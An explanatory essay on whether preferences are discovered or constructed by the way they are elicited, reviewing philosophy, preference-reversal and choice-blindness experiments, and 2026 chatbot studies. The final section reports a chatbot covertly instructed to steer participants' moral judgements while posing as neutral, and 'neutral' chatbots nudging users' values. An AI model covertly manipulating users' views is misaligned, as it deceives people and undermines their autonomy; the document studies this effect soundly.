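# What people really want when the way they are asked shapes the answer

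## What it means to say what someone really wants

A person has a preference when they rank one option over another, such as tea over coffee or a short commute over a bigger salary. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy and to judge whether a policy has made them better off. A doctor with an unconscious patient tries to work out which treatment the patient would have preferred, and AI companies try to fit their systems to what users prefer. All of them first have to find out what the preferences are. Classical theorists of rational choice made this look easy because they assumed that everyone has a stable ranking and can report it when asked.

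Psychologists have spent decades undermining that picture. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, described experiments in which two ways of asking produced different rankings, although classical theory says they should produce the same one, and asked in what sense preferences then exist. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat asking as an intervention in how preferences form, and count recommendation feeds and AI companions as interventions too. If two ways of asking would lead the same person to different preferences, and the person would look back on either with approval, it is not obvious which preference reflects what the person really wanted, or that there is an answer.

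### Preference, elicitation and endorsement

People show preferences in what they choose, state them in words and feel them as attitudes, and these can disagree. A dinner guest may take the fruit and tell the host she prefers it, though she would have enjoyed the cake more. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes enjoying one thing more, as his dog enjoys ground beef more than dry food, from judging one thing better, as a politician does when she prefers one health policy to another. He thinks economists should use "preference" for a judgement of this second kind that takes in everything the person considers relevant. The economist Paul Samuelson had proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone. But people also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize and winning another, as the Stanford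 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out.

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out a preference, such as a question, a choice task, a price, an interview or a long conversation. A constructed preference is one that a person forms during elicitation rather than one they already held. It can still be genuine, as when someone first decides who should inherit their piano at a solicitor's desk, and may last for life.

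People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish he didn't. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of what it is to be a person on second-order desires. An endorsed preference is one that its holder approves of on reflection. The smoker does not endorse his craving, but if he likes chess, he presumably endorses that preference. Endorsement is deeper when a person approves of how the preference came about as well as the preference itself.

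### Three meanings of "really wants"

"She took the job, but it isn't what she really wanted" might mean that she made a mistake, that she is uneasy with the wish she acted on, or that she would have wanted something else had she known more. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Mistakes are the simplest case to think about. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy suppliers that sell the same product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and hardly anyone would deny that they wanted to pay less. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, extend the idea much further. They consider a decision inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of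 willpower.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the idea applies that widely. Mistakes in choosing a tariff can be measured against an independent ranking by price, but most choices have no such ranking. In an experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked to sell, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues also imagine a SuperReasoner, who has the mind of a genius, a perfect memory and iron self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. Better reasoning would help SuperReasoner count the calories, but it is hard to see how he could use it to work out how much to want cake, so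 the cake's position might influence him too.

To learn whether the smoker really wants the cigarette in the endorsing sense, we have to find out what he thinks of his craving. Testing his knowledge or reasoning won't settle this, because he already knows what is in the packet and can reason without error, whether or not he approves of the craving.

In the remaining sense, idealisation, what a person really wants is what they would want under better conditions. In Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those conditions are thorough deliberation, full pertinent information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. This overlaps with correcting mistakes, since Sunstein and Thaler also mention complete information. But correcting a mistake means finding what would serve the person's existing aims, whereas idealisation allows the aims themselves to change.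 A man who has never heard a string quartet might come to care about music more than golf once he knew it better, and it would be hard to predict such a change from what he wants today.

### Unknown and underdefined preferences

When a person cannot say which of two options she prefers, her preference may be unknown, which means that facts about her settle it but nobody, including her, has found it out. Or it may be underdefined, which means that no facts about her settle it.

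Preference logicians have a formal version of the distinction between unknown and underdefined preferences. They call a ranking complete if, for any two options A and B, the person ranks A at least as high as B or B at least as high as A. Real rankings have gaps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them by how the person could fill them. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, typically because the person already had a full ranking but had not thought about it. Others can be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine which will result. The person cannot fill the third kind at all, perhaps because the options are too unlike each other, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps of the first kind are unknown preferences, and the other two kinds are underdefined ones.

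Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, offers a wider vocabulary for the ways in which people fall short of a tidy ranking. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, uses "values" and "preferences" more or less interchangeably, and describes them with four words:

- Contradictory: the person holds firm opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin.
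- Underdefined: the person has no strong opinion, and the answer swings with the phrasing, as when one questioner speaks of saving lives and another of people dying.
- Changeable: values shift, often predictably, with social pressure, new information or a new role in life. A tenant who inherits a block of flats may soon see rent control differently.
- Manipulable: someone else can exploit the weak points of human thinking to push values in a chosen direction, as a politician might by turning a large part of the electorate around with one announcement.

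Manipulable values are a subset of changeable ones, and the word "manipulable" draws attention to whoever is changing them. Armstrong sees no clear line between underdefined and contradictory values. If someone with no settled view has two faint, conflicting leanings and both grow stronger, that person's values become contradictory.

In a comment on the post, zulupineapple argued that the problem is people being bad at predicting consequences, rather than "messy values". On this view, someone who could live for a while in the world where she chose A, and then in the world where she chose B, would have a much firmer preference and be harder to manipulate. If that is right, many preferences that look underdefined are only unknown. But this requires that she reach the same verdict whichever life she tried first, and zulupineapple gives no reason to expect that.

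### Two advisers

A client is torn between job A, which pays well but takes up her evenings, and job B, which pays less but leaves time for her children. One adviser begins by asking what she earns now, what she owes and what she would like to be able to afford. By the end she prefers job A, and the preference lasts. She endorses it, and she thinks starting with money was sensible. If she had gone to an adviser who begins with family, she would have come to prefer job B just as steadily, and would have approved just as much of starting there.

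Some arithmetic helps to show what is at stake. Let job A score 8 out of 10 for income and 3 for family life, and let job B score 4 and 7. If the client gives income a weight *w* and family life the remaining 1 − *w*, then

value of A = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

value of B = 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*

Job A wins whenever *w* is above 0.5. Suppose her weight was exactly 0.6 before she saw any adviser, but she did not know it. Then her preference for job A was unknown. Suppose instead that everything true of her then, including her habits, feelings and commitments, fixed only that *w* lay somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then her preference was underdefined, and each adviser helped her form a weight she did not have before. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought decisions generally work the second way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that people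 give their reasons exact weights by deciding, instead of finding weights that were already there.

The client is invented, but experiments support parts of her story. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, had 80 students rate features of jobs and then choose between two imaginary offers, one with a private office and a short commute, the other with better pay and more holiday. To tip the decision, the experimenters placed one firm in a lively part of town and the other in a dull one. Most students chose the firm in the lively area, and their views of the other features shifted too. Students who chose the firm with the office and short commute rated those features as reliably more important than the other students did after choosing, but not before. In a second experiment, the experimenters did not tip the decision. Ratings began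 to shift before students committed to a choice, although the pattern was clear only for those who chose the better-paid job. The two groups also differed somewhat from the start, so deciding did not create all of the difference between them.

A good location is a reason to take a job, but the order of an adviser's questions is not. *Asymmetric Discounting*, by Weber, Johnson and colleagues, provides closer evidence on the effect of order alone. It examines how impatient people are for a gift certificate, which depends on whether they are choosing to delay it or to receive it sooner. Impatience differed between the two versions when people listed their reasons for taking it now and for waiting in the order that came naturally to each version. The difference vanished when they listed the reasons in the reverse order.

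These experiments did not produce preferences as steady as the client's, which limits the comparison. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job task and found that the shifted ratings had returned to their starting level a week later, and in a further experiment within 15 minutes. A client who takes a job, moves house for it and makes friends there may keep her new preference longer than a student filling in a booklet, but the experiments did not test this. The fading also doesn't show what she wanted all along. The experimenters had made the two offers similarly attractive, so many students whose ratings returned to the starting level would be torn again.

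There are three ways to read her case. The first is that she had a preference before she walked in, and an adviser distorted it. One route revealed that preference and the other hid it, and her later contentment with the wrong job is part of the harm. This reading has defenders. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, for example, replies to critics such as Infante and colleagues on whether informed preferences exist and whether anyone can reconstruct them.

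Alternatively, the truth about what she wants is relative to the route. She wants job A relative to the income-first route and job B relative to the family-first route. These claims are compatible, just as it can be noon in London and morning in New York.

Or there was no fact beforehand. She wants job A now because a conversation made it so, and before the conversation the question had no answer. Sunstein and Thaler come close to this about the cafeteria. If the arrangement of the food has a significant effect on what customers select, they write, then their true preferences "do not formally exist". Yet the same authors also want to correct choices by the standard of what people would choose without their limitations, and Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein cannot take people's own purified preferences as the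 standard while accepting that people have no stable ranking. Armstrong is more consistent. In an earlier post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he compares asking for such people's "real" values to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. (He later proposed a way of synthesising a person's preferences all the same.)

On both of the last two readings, it was already true before any advice that the client would endorse job A if asked about income first and job B if asked about family first. The readings differ on whether that means she already wanted something.

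### The argument for underdefinition

The case for the no-fact reading rests on three premises.

1. Elicitation changes preferences. How someone asks affects what the person comes to prefer, and not only what the person reports.
2. The person would endorse more than one of the end states that different ways of asking produce.
3. No neutral standard picks between those end states.

Therefore, before anyone asked, what the person really wanted was underdefined.

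Anyone who thinks that questions affect people's answers but not their preferences will reject the first premise. The second premise faces two objections: an endorsement counts for little if the adviser produced it along with the preference, and constructed preferences have been found to sometimes fade within minutes. People who believe there is a hidden fact about what the client wants will mostly dispute the third premise, and will propose as a standard what the client would choose without error, with full information, or after a fair process. Those who think the truth is relative to the route can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because they hold that the client's wants were perfectly definite once the route is specified.

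A "neutral" standard has to be one that does not already favour one of the routes. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, show how easily a standard fails that test. An employer deciding whether to enrol staff in the pension plan automatically cannot settle the matter by asking what staff choose, if their choice depends on which arrangement they start from. The third premise also has to mean that no neutral standard exists. If one exists but nobody has found it yet, the client's preference may only be unknown, and the coffee mug evidence alone does not rule that out.

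Even if all three premises hold for this client, they need not hold for the next one. A man who gives income a weight of 0.8, and won't move far from it, will prefer job A after seeing either adviser. The client herself also has some settled preferences. At any weight she could adopt, she would prefer either of the other jobs to a job C that scores 3 for income and 2 for family life.

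## How questions create the preferences they measure

Experiments on whether a question can change a preference usually involve small things, such as bets, bottles of wine and unpleasant noises. Experimenters can ask the same person two versions of a question, or ask similar people the same question after different preliminaries. The classical assumption that equivalent versions produce the same ranking is called procedure invariance. The first famous evidence against it came from studies of gambling.

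### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same average value. One bet in each pair, the P bet, offered a high probability of winning a modest sum. The other, the $ bet, offered a smaller chance of winning much more. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average value of $3.95. The $ bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average value of $3.94.

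Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. In two of the experiments they named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, and in the other the highest price they would pay for it. The table gives the share of choices that people later contradicted with their prices, calculated from the published proportions.

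| Experiment | Participants | Price asked for | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | selling, real play | 56% | 11% |

Students in the first experiment rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The ratings were just as high for choices they later contradicted, so the students were not wavering between bets they liked equally.

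Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it. If *p* is the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet, fitting the model to the three experiments required *p*(1 − *p*) to be between about 0.27 and 0.32, which is impossible because *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 0.25.

The men in the third experiment had good reason to answer carefully. They played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. To price a bet, each man named his lowest selling price, and the experimenter spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played it. Under these rules, his best strategy was to name exactly what the bet was worth to him. If he named a lower price, he could have to sell the bet for less than it was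 worth to him, and if he named a higher one, he could miss an offer he would have liked.

The answers of one participant show why no single ranking fits both tasks. Bet A gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. He chose B on all three occasions, but his final prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. If a price is the sum he values exactly as much as the bet, his answers form a chain:

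B is better than A, which is worth 550 points, which is better than 400 points, which is what B is worth.

So B would have to be better than itself. To restore a ranking, he has to give up his choice or change at least one of the prices.

The inconsistency could also lose him points. Suppose he buys A for 550 points, swaps it for B, which he prefers, and then sells B for 400. He has lost 150 points, holds no bet, and could repeat the cycle. The experimenters described this trap, known as a money pump, to participants who would not change their answers. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked this man, he said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

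The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 men. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings. One interviewee said his choices and bids came from "two different models" and that he wouldn't change them. People can evidently endorse two conflicting answers, although most of these men did not. But the interviewer became increasingly directive with anyone who held out, so the nine who changed their answers may have been responding to pressure as much as recognising a mistake.

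### Why the two tasks disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people attend to different features of a bet when they price it than when they choose between two bets. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, because it is already in money, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment tends to be too small, which hardly affects the price of a 99% chance of $4 but makes the price of a 33% chance of $16 much too high. People choosing between two bets don't have this starting point.

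The 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment varied enough to check this. The larger the possible loss on the $ bet compared with the P bet, the more people chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes correlated with prices (0.55) but had essentially no relation to choices (−0.03).

Preference reversals might occur because people's preferences are circular or because the prices they give don't match their preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, attribute them mostly to the prices, and especially to people overpricing bets with a low probability and a high payoff. They explain this by scale compatibility, meaning that payoffs count for more when the answer also has to be in money. Choices might still reveal preferences people already hold, even if prices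 don't, but it is not obvious that choices deserve more trust, since those in the second experiment barely responded to the size of the prizes.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered whether participants reversed their preferences because they had too little at stake, were indifferent or confused, or were suspicious of experimenters who were psychologists. The reversals still occurred, and were more common when people played for real money. Grether and Plott wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest choices.

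Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among experienced gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. The effect also occurs outside gambling. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods, and could predict how the ranking would differ between choosing and naming a price. A government that asks citizens what they would pay for cleaner air may therefore get a different ranking of its projects than if it asked them to choose.

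### Arbitrary prices that fit together

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used starting prices unrelated to the product, whereas the starting point in the gambling experiments was a feature of the bet. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, chocolates and two bottles of wine. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. They could end up actually buying one of the products.

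Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the higher-rated wine above the lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

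To explain this effect, Ariely and colleagues suppose that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. A woman might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Because her number ends in 25, she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, and she could say yes or no. If she happens to say yes, the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her, and her later prices have to be consistent with that answer. They call this imprinting, because an answer that could have gone either way becomes a precedent.

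Wine has a market price, and people might think the number hints at it, so the next experiments used an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Participants heard the noise before they priced it. Experimenters asked some of the 132 participants, hypothetically, whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and asked others about 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they required for noises of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group for 60, and those who had seen no number for 44. All groups sensibly asked for more to hear longer noises, with the average price rising from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 66 cents for a minute.

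Changing only the order of the questions had a similar effect. In a version with longer noises, some people priced them from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. Both groups priced the 300-second noise second. They wanted $5.56 for it if they had started with the shortest noise and $3.65 if they had started with the longest.

Another experiment tested whether the first number people saw influenced them more than the latest one. Its 44 participants said how much they wanted to be paid to listen to three different noises, with starting numbers of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers. The rising group, which had just seen 90 cents, asked for 45 cents on average, while the falling group, which had just seen 10 cents, asked for 63. If people had treated the numbers as information about what the noises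 were worth, the order should have made no difference.

It is less clear that the numbers changed how people felt about the noise. In one experiment, participants ranked it against annoyances such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off, and the starting number had no detectable effect on the ranking. In another, people chose between hearing the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. In one group 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both results fit the view that questions affect people's answers but not their preferences.

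Ariely and colleagues have a partial reply from a version of the experiment without money. They had 59 people choose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. People who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would listen for 162. The arbitrary number changed what people were willing to endure. But that number and their answers were both lengths of time, which leaves open how far such an effect spreads beyond the original scale.

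### Defending an answer one never gave

People may also learn what they prefer from what they appear to have said or done. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how closely people keep track of their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

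Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they reported afterwards. When they did not notice, they generally explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

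Failing to notice a swap does not show that a person's preference changed. They may have only slightly preferred one face, or trusted the experimenter more than their own memory. The same laboratory later tried the method on political opinions, which people might be expected to know they hold. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). People detected no more than 22% of the changes.

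*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect on people's attitudes. In the first experiment, 140 students used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One was that the state should take schools back from local councils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each student, after the software had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the students only read out their position, and the others also explained it. Everyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

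The students accepted 52% of the altered answers. When they rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, they took the side opposite their original view in 73% of the cases where they had accepted an altered answer. About a week later, the figure was 41%, compared with 12% for statements where the software had not altered the answer.

Those figures make the effect look stronger than it is, because the students who accepted a false answer were already less confident of their original views than those who corrected one (56 against 70 out of 100). A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, whether accepted or corrected, since the software picked at random which statements to alter. By that measure, attitudes moved about 13 points towards the false answer within minutes. After a week the effect was still present but modest, at a little under 5 points.

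The same caution applies to the finding that giving reasons made the shift larger. Among students who accepted a false answer, those who had explained themselves moved nearly 10 points further in the first follow-up. But the students who gave explanations had also corrected more of the false answers, 53% against 44%, so those who still accepted one may have held weaker views to begin with. Across all altered answers, explaining made no significant difference to the shift. Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people and found the same pattern, including the larger shift among those who argued for an accepted answer. If arguing for an answer does make the shift larger, that matters for any adviser who asks people to justify themselves, whether a careers counsellor or a chatbot.

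The usual explanation is self-inference, in which people work out what they think from their own answers, much as an onlooker would. *Depolarizing American voters* explains its results this way, after finding that false feedback could make both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate. The inference seems to persist after the evidence for it is gone. In an experiment from *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people came to like faces they had apparently chosen, and still liked them more after learning that the choice had been random. If they had simply reasoned "I picked her, so I must like her", they should have returned to their earlier view.

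Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the trick only after the last questionnaire, so the ratings do not show how many would have kept their new opinion if they had known where it came from. The stronger kind of endorsement requires keeping the opinion with that knowledge.

### Constructed or discovered

Slovic and the consumer researchers John Payne and James Bettman interpret such evidence as showing that people often construct their preferences. In their view, people change strategies to suit the task.

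Plott instead proposed in 1996 that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice to act on them. Under this discovered-preference hypothesis, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first. With repetition, real incentives and feedback, they find out what they want and their choices become stable. An economist who holds this view can accept all the results above and attribute them to mistakes people make when they are inexperienced.

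Stable answers don't show which of these views is right, because coherent arbitrariness also predicts that people will stick to the precedent set by their first answer. Even the disappearance of reversals would not be enough. The man who priced A at 550 points and B at 400 could become consistent by lowering his price for A, raising his price for B, or switching his choice, and any of these changes would protect him from a money pump. The discovered-preference hypothesis would be supported only if people who started with different answers ended up with the same one.

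Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, gave people incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) note that the experiment made reversals less common, as Plott would expect. But Ariely and colleagues point out that people who bid in these auctions also adjusted their bids to the market price. That price reflects other people's bids, so some of the decline in reversals may have come from copying.

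Ariely and colleagues ran auctions to distinguish copying from discovery. Groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid for listening to the noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents, and others $1. Over nine rounds, bids within each group drew closer together, but the price still depended on the starting amount. Payments averaged 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. Nine rounds in under half an hour is not much practice, though, and a supporter of Plott could reasonably ask for a longer trial.

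That supporter could also question the starting effect, because attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had at most weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. If the two groups hardly differ at the start, their failure to converge is weak evidence against Plott.

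The evidence for preference reversals is stronger. Collins and James attribute them to the response mode combined with some randomness in people's choices, so some of the inconsistency may be noise, though noise alone cannot produce it. Researchers are still working out what each response mode does. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* examines why other available options affect people more when they choose than when they name a price. One of the gamblers in 1971 noticed something similar, saying that a bet's worth to him changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

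It is uncertain how long the preference changes in choice blindness last. Strandberg and colleagues found a shift after a week in both of their experiments, but they also report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used faces, found a shift in the short term but none a week later.

In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) write that most researchers take a middle position, that consumers construct preferences when they are new to something. The experiments mostly fit this view. Practice can plausibly reveal a preference when a person makes the same choice often and soon feels the result, as with lunch or the route to work. Some preferences, such as wanting the better of two wines, need no practice. People were also most likely to catch a false answer when their original opinion was both extreme and confidently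 held. Construction better explains how people answer questions about unfamiliar trade-offs, such as money against clean air, and questions for which they have only a loose range of acceptable answers.

People get much less practice choosing a career than choosing lunch. The client who takes job A finds out what it is like but gets no feedback on job B, and she can't make the choice again without the experience of job A. Even if she already has a preference to discover, she can't get the kind of repetition that Plott relied on.

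## How conversations with AI systems change what people value

A client torn between two jobs might now describe them to a chatbot instead of a careers adviser. The chatbot will discuss them for as long as she likes, and its replies affect which considerations she thinks about first and how long she spends on each. The laboratory work on bets, wine and unpleasant noises mostly concerned prices and small choices, so it gives little idea of whether talking to a chatbot could change how much she cares about money or family. Several experiments published in 2026 come closer to testing this. All of them found that chatbots can change people's judgements, but the size and duration of the change varied.

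### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and gave them eight descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is poor at her job. In another, a judge takes on a criminal case in which a friend is the defendant. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and then rated how much punishment it deserved. After a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, they rated the same act again.

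For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and secretly tried to move the participant's rating. The researchers instructed it to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and never to state which way it was steering. If the first rating was below 5, the chatbot raised points that made the act look worse, such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was above 5, it raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a second chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

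Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more. The table gives their average immorality ratings.

| Conversation | People | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

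The changes in the first two rows were statistically significant at both later stages, and those in the third were not. The ratings seem to have stayed changed over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger during that time, but the further movement after the conversation was too small to distinguish from chance.

The stricter condition has only 26 people because the other 21 first rated all four of their acts 5 or higher. A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot only pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that started on the same side of the scale but came with an unrelated conversation. Those ratings did not move during the session, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. But the high ratings in this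 comparison group fell over the following two weeks, and the check compared the second rating with the third, not the first with the third. It is therefore unclear how much of the lasting change towards leniency came from the chatbot.

Reflection might also have moderated people's views. Someone who judges an act in 13 seconds and then spends five minutes thinking about it may well settle on a less extreme rating, whichever way the chatbot argues. The unrelated conversations can't rule this out because nobody in them discussed the act. It would have helped to include a chatbot that discussed the act without steering people, or one that pushed low ratings lower.

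In another analysis, Teng and colleagues combined both directions into a single index, the change in the direction the chatbot pushed as a fraction of the first rating. Two weeks later, the index averaged 0.158, compared with 0.030 for the unrelated conversations. They removed two outliers first, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043), so a couple of unusual participants could affect the result.

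### A shift that had nearly gone by the next task

Few people who ask a chatbot for advice are using one secretly instructed to change their minds. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots instructed not to take sides. They asked 200 adults in the United States to advise strangers on three real dilemmas taken from Reddit. One dilemma, which resembles the client's, was whether to accept a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in a preferred city with a partner. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants answered questions about their own values.

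For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The other 50 participants read an AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire described people who cared about different things, and participants rated how much each person was like them, from 1 to 6. Seven of the items concerned personal values, such as independence and achievement, and ten concerned social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. The main measure was

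personal focus = average rating of the personal items − average rating of the social items

A score of zero means equal weight on the personal and social sides. All four groups began slightly below zero, on the social side. After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen more among people who talked to a chatbot than among those who read the text. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, which are small to medium effects of between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the rise came from items about personal success, and participants did not rate caring for others much lower than before.

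Everyone then spent about six minutes advising on the third dilemma without any AI. By the end, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08. Roughly a third of this narrowing came from the reading group's score continuing to rise, so chatbot users' scores fell back less sharply than the comparison suggests.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Talking to a chatbot took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and participants had to send at least five messages, so the extra thinking may have contributed. Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three chatbots reflect the individualist outlook common in Western societies. That would explain why all three moved people in the same direction, but they did not test this.

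### Changed values and salient ones

Psychologists distinguish a person's broad ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular decision. A conversation can make a value more salient, so that it comes to mind more easily and counts for more for a while, without changing the broader ranking. This would explain why the shift that Rahman and colleagues found mostly faded within minutes, much as shifts in ratings of job features did in earlier experiments. The fading also suggests that participants already had priorities to return to, since there would be no obvious reason for priorities created entirely by the conversation to revert.

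Persistence is better evidence that a value has changed, but Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time. Two weeks later, a participant might remember a good point about that particular manager, or roughly what number she gave last time, without caring more about fairness. If she did care more about fairness, she should also judge a new case of favouritism more harshly, but the experiment included no new cases.

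We might also expect her to want the manager punished more, but the evidence is mixed. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, people's punishment ratings were significantly higher two weeks later but not straight after the conversation. When it argued for leniency, they did not change significantly at either point. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate judgement. That is reasonable, but it also makes the result look more like a change of verdict on particular acts than a change in moral values.

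Rahman and colleagues used a new case for their final measurement, which is a harder test. But by then time had passed and the subject had changed, and either could have made the shift fade. If participants had gone back to the second dilemma, the considerations they had discussed might have seemed just as important again. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because a conversation could lastingly change what someone thinks about one case without having a detectable effect on their general priorities a few minutes later.

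Short interventions sometimes do more than this. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects other researchers still detected four weeks later. The exercise was openly about the value it was meant to strengthen, whereas the thinking partner's instructions mentioned no values.

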